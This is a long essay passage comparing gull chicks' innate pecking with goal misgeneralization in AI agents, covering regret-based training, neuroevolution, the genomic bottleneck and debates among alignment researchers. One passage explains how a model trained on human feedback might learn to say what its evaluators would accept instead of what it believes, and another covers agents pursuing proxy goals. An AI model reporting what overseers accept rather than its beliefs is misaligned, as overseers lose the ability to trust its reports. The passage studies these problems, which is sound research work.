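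The misidentification reading fits this case well. The evaluator corrects the agent's estimate of what it can reach and leaves the task reward unchanged. If the agent then does better, at least part of the problem was a false belief. We can't run this test on the CoinRun agent, because nobody has identified a separate part of it that represents what a coin is or where coins are. The thesis's agents also differ from the chick in that they pursue something that isn't there, while the chick pecks at a real stick.

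### Goals that training can't tell apart

If an agent's training never separates two goals, we can't rely on the training to have given it the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this precise by sorting training levels into types. In a non-distinguishing level, every best way to pursue the proxy goal is also a best way to pursue the true one. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy goal as well as possible and still do badly on the true one. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse's cheese is usually on a dish, and while the two are together, going to the dish is as good as going to the cheese.

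Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the dish in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the dish loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can produce such an agent. The paper proves more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy (here, the dish) whenever the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal is no greater than the shortfall that training tolerates.

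The paper's alternative is to train on the levels where the agent currently has the most *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is off the dish, so it sees more of those levels. The paper proves that an agent whose worst-case regret is close enough to the minimum will also do well on any new mixture of the same levels.

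In practice, with ordinary training, the mouse with the dish pursued the wrong thing unless at least about 1% of levels were distinguishing, and agents in two other environments needed about 10%. Methods based on regret mostly coped when distinguishing levels were rarer, but they did worse when the software estimated regret badly. When there were no distinguishing levels at all, these methods could succeed only if they could create some.

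This training can correct an agent without showing whether it was mistaken about the cue or pursuing the cue itself. When the cheese and the dish are apart, a mouse that takes the dish for a sign of cheese can learn that it isn't one, and a mouse that wants dishes can learn to want cheese. The paper allows for this by describing agents as behaving "as if" they pursued the proxy.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which also concerns goals that training can't distinguish, goes further and treats the failure as a failure of goals. But its formal setting assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. If the agent's input contains a red stick, the agent believes that there is a red stick. Because the proofs rule out misperception from the start, they can't show whether a real agent, such as the chick, has misperceived something.

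The same paper explains why we couldn't replace these indirect tests by asking a system that can talk what it takes the object to be and simply trusting its answer. Suppose a system is trained to say whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's judgements as feedback. Even if all of those judgements are right, the system might learn to report what it believes about the code, or it might learn to say what the engineer would say. Its answers would differ only on code that the engineer would get wrong.

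The paper proves that training that relies on feedback about behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest system in such cases, if nothing else about the training favours one capable system over another. If an agent ran past a coin and then told us that it hadn't recognized the coin, it could therefore be saying so because its trainers would have accepted that answer. The proof doesn't rule out methods that also use what is happening inside the system, but those require us to find its beliefs there first.

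## Does it matter that natural selection, and not learning, fixed the cue?

Training rewarded the maze agents for reaching yellow lines, and many of them later went to yellow gems. A newly hatched gull chick pecks at red things although it has never been rewarded for pecking. It inherited the tendency from ancestors that pecked, got fed and lived to breed.

Some AI safety researchers use evolution as a model of how training can go wrong, because it selected animals for one thing and produced animals that pursue another. Others think the two processes are too different for us to learn much about AI from the comparison. The gull chick is a useful case because selection shaped its first peck and learning begins to reshape its pecking within days.

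### How each process changes behaviour

Natural selection shaped the chick's first peck roughly like this.

1. Each chick inherits a genome that differs a little from either parent's, because of mutation and the mixing of genes.
2. The genome guides the growth of a body and a brain.
3. The bird may starve in the nest, or it may live to breed for many years.
4. Genomes that leave more copies become more common.

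Gradient training changes a neural network in a different way.

1. The network receives an input, such as a picture of a maze, and produces an output, such as a move.
2. A formula scores the output by its error or by the reward that follows.
3. The training program estimates, for every weight in the network, how the score would change if that weight were slightly higher. Together these numbers are the gradient.
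4. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the score, then repeats the process, often millions of times.

A gull that dies early passes on fewer copies of all its genes, whether it died because it pecked badly or because a fox caught it. Gradient training, by contrast, adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error. Learning within the chick's lifetime is a third process, which resembles gradient training in some ways but doesn't resemble selection at all.

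| | Natural selection | Gradient training | Learning in the chick's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | The mix of genomes in a population | Every weight in one network | Connections in one brain |
| **Feedback** | How many offspring each bird leaves | An error or reward for the network's outputs | Food, or its absence, after a peck |
| **How much it can specify** | No more than a genome can hold | A separate value for each weight | Whatever the chick's experience allows |
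| **How fast it corrects an error** | Over generations | Within a training run | Within minutes or days |

In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2020) compared human evolution to machine learning that takes one gradient step per decade. The comparison also applies to gulls, although they breed sooner than people do.

Neither natural selection nor gradient training corrects harmless errors. Hailman noted that laughing gull chicks rarely peck when no parent is present, so pecks at the wrong object probably do wild chicks very little harm. Gradient training likewise doesn't correct a fault that never affects the score.

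### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves that evolution can be equivalent to training by gradient descent, even though evolution works by trial and error and never calculates a gradient.

They considered a single network with weights *x* and a loss *U*(*x*), which is lower when the network performs better. At each step, a mutation adds to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. If the loss doesn't rise, the network keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the network keeps the mutation with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*U*), so a larger *β* means stricter selection.

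When the mutations are small, the average change in each weight per step is

−(*βσ*²/2) × ∂*U*/∂*x*ᵢ.

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2. Random mutations are as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. The network keeps every mutation that lowers the loss but only some of those that raise it, and it is least likely to keep those that raise it most. On average, it therefore moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

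A single run is much noisier, and only the average over many runs from the same starting point follows the gradient. Suppose *β* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in some weight. The average step is then −0.01, but a typical mutation is about ten times as large, in either direction. If every mutation that raises the loss is rejected, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

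Gull evolution doesn't meet several of the conditions for this result. Whitelam and colleagues mutated one network's weights directly, and they say that more complicated schemes, such as communicating populations or changing network structures, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Gulls evolve in populations and mix their genes, and their loss function isn't fixed, since the same genome may do well in one decade and badly in the next.

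Most importantly, a mutation changes a gull's brain only indirectly, by changing its genome. One mutation might alter thousands of neural connections at once, and there may be no mutation that alters only the connection that needs changing. So even if selection followed a gradient, the gradient would be over genomes, and selection could change a chick's brain only in ways that some genetic change can produce.

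### How much can a genome specify?

A large brain has far more connections than a genome could list. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the human genome at about 10⁹ bits of information and the wiring of the human cortex at 10¹⁵ bits or more. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, a term from co-author Anthony Zador's earlier work. *Lost in translation* puts the genome at about 6 × 10⁹ bits, roughly the capacity of a compact disc, and finds that the brain needs over 10,000 times as much, even counting only one bit for each synapse.

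A genome can hold the full wiring of a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a list of which neurons connect to which would need about 302², or 90,000, bits. Its genome could hold about 200 million bits.

A genome that can't list connections can still contain rules for making them, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours". Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill such rules could encode. They built a small "genomic" network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair of neurons generates a much larger network. They trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used it to rebuild the large network, and repeated the cycle.

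The large networks performed well before any training of their own. On recognizing handwritten digits, where guessing gets 10% right, a fully trained network got about 98%. A network built from a genomic network with 322 times fewer parameters started at 94%, and one built from a genomic network with 1,038 times fewer started at 79%.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a response encoded in a genome is cruder than a learned one, and so more likely to misfire. Simulated cheetahs that learned to run without a genomic bottleneck often ended up tumbling on their heads or gliding on their backs. Those with a bottleneck ran conventionally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. But a bottleneck network that could recognize digits learned to sort pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than an untrained one.

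The model also differs from biology in ways that could affect these results. It uses gradients for both evolution and learning, and it feeds what each network learns back into the genome, which real gulls can't do.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that natural selection might favour brains that search for ways to reach a goal, because it specifies brains through DNA, and a general search procedure can take less information to describe than a long list of responses. Deep learning sets weights directly, so it lacks this pressure. The argument gives little reason to expect such a search behind begging, since "peck at thin, red, moving things" is a very short description.

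The bottleneck limits the total amount of information, so we can infer little from it about any one response. A genome that can encode a worm's entire wiring could encode an elaborate pecking circuit if pecking mattered enough. Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple formula to show why inborn skill might matter. If *c* is the fraction of the time that an animal responds correctly, and *α* is how much the skill matters to survival, its chance of surviving each period is 1 − *α*(1 − *c*).

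Suppose *α* is 0.1. A chick that responds correctly 90% of the time has a 99% chance of surviving each period, and one that responds correctly 10% of the time has a 91% chance. If neither improves, their chances of surviving 20 periods are about 82% and 15%. A chick that can learn will improve, but only if it survives the early periods.

*Complex computation from developmental priors* similarly suggests that crucial behaviours become innate when the pressure to survive outweighs learning, and gives the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. A gull chick that doesn't peck when its parents come to feed it will starve, as Ross-Smith points out, so its peck is a strong candidate for this kind of innate behaviour.

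### What can a genome connect a response to?

Even a genome with plenty of room can connect a response only to something whose location in the brain is predictable. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that most of what an animal learns doesn't meet this requirement.

The argument compares a genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but the engineers can't write code in advance that reads this concept, because they don't know where in the network it will form. Similarly, a genome can't specify a circuit that makes us afraid whenever we think about death if it can't specify where in the brain those thoughts will occur.

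The senses are different because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. Turner readily accepts that a genome could wire those cells to a detector for something such as cute faces.

Turner rejects the possible reply that everybody's concepts form in roughly the same places, because people who are blind from birth develop brains with a very different layout. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being where sighted people have it would fail in blind people, yet they care about others too.

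Turner gives only about a 3% chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought. Turner lowered this estimate from 8%, partly because of an argument about pecking. Lorenz had called chicks' pecking innate. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that Zing-Yang Kuo had traced it to movements that develop inside the egg, and that the word "innate" discourages people from looking for such origins.

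Commenters on Turner's post suggested two ways around the problem. Animals regulated hunger and other bodily states long before they had complicated brains, so a genome can build goals on the signals for those states without locating any learned concept. Or a crude inborn detector might pick out the right concept as it forms. In imprinting, for example, a simple detector seems to get a young bird to attend to its mother, and the bird then learns what she looks like. This may not apply to gulls, since Ross-Smith reports no evidence that gull chicks imprint.

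A genome can connect a response to redness, thinness and movement, and probably to hunger. If Turner is right, it can't connect one to a learned concept of a parent or of food, and a newly hatched chick has had little chance to form either. This counts against the idea that the chick's first peck comes from a mistaken belief that the stick is a parent or a meal. (Millikan's theory could still count the chick's signal as false, because it doesn't require the chick to have such concepts.)

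A genome could specify a simpler kind of misidentification by building in a drive to relieve hunger and an expectation that pecking red things will relieve it, but this requires building in more than a reflex does.

Selection therefore makes the reflex and cue-goal readings more likely than misidentification for the first peck, but only moderately, because Turner's argument is easiest to accept for a brain that learns its concepts from scratch, and a gull chick may hatch with more built in than a human baby. The argument doesn't help us choose between the reflex and cue-goal readings, since a genome could connect a red detector to the muscles that produce a peck or to whatever makes an experience rewarding.

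### A second process starts within days

Hailman later reported in *How an Instinct is Learned* (Scientific American, 1969) that gull chicks' feeding instinct isn't fully developed at birth and that experience strongly affects how it develops. Ross-Smith's review of later work describes several changes that happen at once.

**Food changes which objects chicks prefer.** Chicks fed with a particular model for several days can come to peck it more than models they first preferred. Experimenters have used food to train laughing gull and American herring gull chicks to prefer the heads of other species. In one case, kittiwakes raised a black-headed gull chick, and by its third day it had the same preferences as kittiwake chicks.

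This training works only if inexperienced chicks already peck at the model sometimes. Selection therefore affects both what a chick does first and what it can learn, because it provides the pecks that food then strengthens.

Black-headed gull chicks peck readily at a red bill, but the bill loses its effect if it never brings food. Among laughing gull chicks aged five or six days, those that had often seen a model head without food pecked at it much less than those that had never seen it. They may have learned that the head brought no food, or they may have grown used to it.

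Some changes in a chick's behavior happen without practice. A chick's aim improves until it is three or four days old, even if it grows up in the dark. Franklin's gull chicks that have never seen a model respond less to flat heads at four days than they do just after hatching. An experimenter who compares older and younger chicks could easily mistake changes like these for learning.

Chicks also learn to recognize their nest site by about two days and their parents, by sight and sound, within a week. Ross-Smith's heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked less than the lighter ones at flat card heads but more at real gull heads.

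By contrast, inexperienced chicks can be unselective. Nine incubator-hatched chicks pecked about equally at card heads whose red spot was in the usual place, in the wrong place or missing. Ross-Smith suggests that this could be useful, because a chick will peck even at parents with small or faint spots, and can then quickly learn what they look like. If so, selection fixed only a rough version of the cue, and chicks learn the details.

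A chick a few days old is more likely than a hatchling to be misidentifying the cue, because it may have learned something about parents and food and so could be wrong about them. Its preferences also come to depend on which cues accompany food, which we wouldn't expect if it wanted only the red spot it was born to peck. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because food can also give a reflex a new trigger or make a new cue attractive, as in sign-tracking.

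The ringed rod may be an exception. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked it at a consistently high rate whatever other objects they saw in the same experiment, while their response to a normal card head varied a lot. Selection may explain more of the rod's attraction, and learning may be less able to change it. But these experiments never paired the rod with food or showed it to the same chick day after day without food, so they don't show how far training could change the response.

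### Is a taste for ice cream a mistake?

Ice cream is a common example in the dispute about evolution and AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it to illustrate how a system can end up wanting something it was not trained to want. Evolution favoured people who sought out the most nourishing food available to them, and their descendants seek out ice cream, which none of those ancestors ate.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks a person's taste for ice cream isn't a case of misgeneralization. A person eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again. This is what we would expect reward to do. Anyone who looked at what the person ate and what was rewarding could have predicted the result.

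Pope also objects to treating our ancestors' lives as our training data. When machine learning researchers talk about a shift in conditions, they mean that a system that has already been trained receives new inputs. A person born today is instead a new learner, who has eaten different food from our ancestors from the start. Pope concludes that evolution is nearly useless for predicting how deep learning will turn out, and that the lesson of ice cream is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour.

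Critics made several replies.

- One critic agreed that a person who learns to like ice cream is doing what their reward circuits trained them to do, but thought the failure lay in the reward circuits themselves. Engineers could make the same kind of error by choosing a reward because it is simple. Pope's answer is that engineers can also choose the training data and correct a reward that they got wrong, whereas evolution can do neither during an animal's life.
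- Another pointed out that this control won't last if an AI keeps learning after its release, because it will then have experiences that nobody chose.
- A third suggested a case that would count as misgeneralization even on Pope's terms. Someone who learns from ice cream to enjoy licking cold things might go on to lick a frozen metal pole.

A 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman helps show where the gull chick fits in. They evolved virtual creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature had an *action network*, which controlled its movements, and an *evaluation network*, which scored how well it was doing. The genes set the starting weights of the action network and the fixed weights of the evaluation network. During its life, a creature learned by adjusting its action network to get better evaluations.

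The ice cream example is about the evaluation network, which rates sugar and fat highly. The chick's first peck comes from the starting weights of the action network, which produce behaviour before any evaluation has changed it. Pope's account therefore applies only to some chicks.

| | What has happened so far | Does reward explain the peck at the stick? |
|---|---|---|
| **A new hatchling pecks a stick** | No peck has ever brought it food | No |
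| **A chick that got food from a stick pecks it again** | Pecks at this stick brought food | Yes, as with ice cream |
| **A chick that got food from its parents pecks its first stick** | Pecks at a bill brought food | Only in part, as with the metal pole |

Pope divides behaviour into what training directly rewarded and what arose in any other way, and thinks that most serious worries about AI concern the second kind. If only the chick's own experience counts as training, the hatchling's peck belongs to the second kind.

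We could instead count the ancestors' lives as training, but then Pope's point about new learners is much weaker. A modern child learns what to eat from modern food, whereas a hatchling hasn't learned anything from sticks. When it encounters its first stick, it responds in a way that evolved in nests full of gull bills, which is close to what machine learning researchers mean by a shift in conditions.

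Pope could reply that the chick isn't entirely new to the world. Its movements develop in the egg, and it may have begun to learn its parents' calls there. It may also find the first touch of something red rewarding, which would help to explain the second peck, but no earlier reward explains the first.

The chick is therefore a better example than ice cream for those who compare evolution with training. It supports the fairly modest claim that a response which worked in past conditions can misfire in new ones without any reward for misfiring. It doesn't show how often this will happen in AI systems.

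### Does a frozen network resemble a hatchling?

Engineers often stop changing a network's weights after training. The network's response to a new object then depends on weights that earlier objects shaped, and failing won't change those weights. A chick facing its first stick is in a similar position, except that it can start learning straight away. A chick that has spent a week with its parents is more like a network still in training.

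By this comparison, the frozen network is more like the hatchling than the experienced chick. The closest artificial equivalent of a hatchling may be one of Shuvaev and colleagues' networks before its first training step. It can already recognize most digits, although it has had no feedback itself.

The comparison has two problems. First, a language model can use new information in a conversation while its weights stay the same. One of Pope's critics therefore compared the model's training to evolution and the text it is reading to an animal's lifetime. On that view, a model at the start of a conversation resembles the hatchling, and one that has read a long text resembles the older chick.

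Second, a frozen network got its weights in a very different way from how natural selection fixes an animal's cue. Gradient training adjusted all the weights, including those that make up any concepts the network formed, so it could attach a response to a learned concept. Turner thinks a genome can't do this. The agent that ran past the coin might have had some concept of a coin and failed to recognize one in a new place. A hatchling is less likely to have a concept of a parent to misapply.

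Gradient training thus leaves more room for misidentification than natural selection does, but that doesn't make misidentification the most likely reading. Training is just as capable of producing a network that pursues a colour or follows a rule, and the result depends on the data and the network.

### Was evolution aiming at anything?

The comparison between evolution and training also assumes that evolution selects for a single thing, usually fitness. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues that fitness measures which genomes are spreading and is not a target that selection keeps pushing animals towards. The traits that selection favours can even reverse. For example, some bacteria make a poison together with its antidote, and selection favours making both in some conditions and neither in others.

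Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go. Its best tactics changed as its opponents improved, but its training always rewarded winning. A program equivalent to the bacteria would get rewards for winning until it won consistently, and then for losing.

This matters to Sotala because people draw two conclusions from evolution. Sotala accepts the weaker one, that a system may behave in unexpected ways in new conditions. The stronger one is that human history shows an AI will, by default, turn disastrously away from what its training rewarded. That conclusion assumes humans had an original goal to turn away from, and Sotala doesn't think they did.

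A critic replied that the argument needs only drives abstract enough to produce very different actions when the world changes, not a single goal. For example, fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they led people to wipe out smallpox only recently. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to destroy a disease, so wiping out smallpox is hardly a sharp turn away from their values.

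The gull chick supports only the weaker conclusion. It pecks a stick much as it would peck a bill, but the result is different.

Sotala's objection also seems weaker for pecking than for poison. For a very long time, parents have presumably fed chicks that peck, so selection has had a fairly steady direction. Ross-Smith found that the pecking of newly hatched chicks barely varied with egg size, laying order or nest quality, and suggests that evolution has fine-tuned the response. So it is reasonable to treat getting fed as the base objective for this one behaviour, even if evolution as a whole has no single objective.

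### Built-in steering and learned goals

Byrnes thinks the usual comparison leaves out a layer. In a *search over algorithms*, an outer process tries many inner systems and keeps those that score well. In a *steered optimizer*, the inner system learns and plans throughout its life, while a second system monitors it and sends signals, such as rewards, that push it towards certain goals.

Byrnes believes that brains fit both descriptions. Evolution searched over whole brains, and within each brain a steering system guides the part that does most of the learning, the neocortex in mammals and the pallium in birds. When a new food tastes wonderful, the steering system gives you a new goal, and you may then make elaborate plans to eat that food again.

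A later post by Byrnes, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of learning in such a system. Being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your picture of the world but not your desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives you a new desire. The built-in reward system is much simpler than the desires it produces. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the human reward system, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants.

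With this extra layer, an animal's goals can go wrong in two ways. Its built-in rewards may be a poor guide to what helped its ancestors, as when a person loves ice cream. Or its learned desires may be a poor guide to its built-in rewards, as when someone has always avoided a food they would enjoy.

Byrnes also describes how a crude built-in detector could help an animal learn something more sophisticated. He suggests that people have inborn detectors for faces, voices and human touch, and that while these are active, the brain trains a richer model of other people, which keeps working when nobody is there. A gull chick's red detector might similarly keep the chick's attention on its parents' bills until it has learned what its parents look like. The detector would then be a way to start useful learning, rather than the chick's goal or a belief about food.

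The post is mainly about how long desires should keep changing. The longer they change, the more closely they fit the built-in reward, including its flaws. But if they stop changing early, they may depend too much on what the system happened to experience first.

The predicted effect of experience on the chick depends on its built-in reward. If the reward is food, more experience should turn the chick away from a rod that never feeds it. If touching something red and striped is itself rewarding, more experience could make the chick keener on the rod, because the rod offers more of that reward than a real bill does.

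The decline in pecking at unrewarded bills fits the first possibility better, though a chick that was getting used to the bill would also peck less. But if chicks shown a rod without food every day came to peck it more than chicks of the same age that had never seen one, this would be good evidence that the rod was rewarding in itself.
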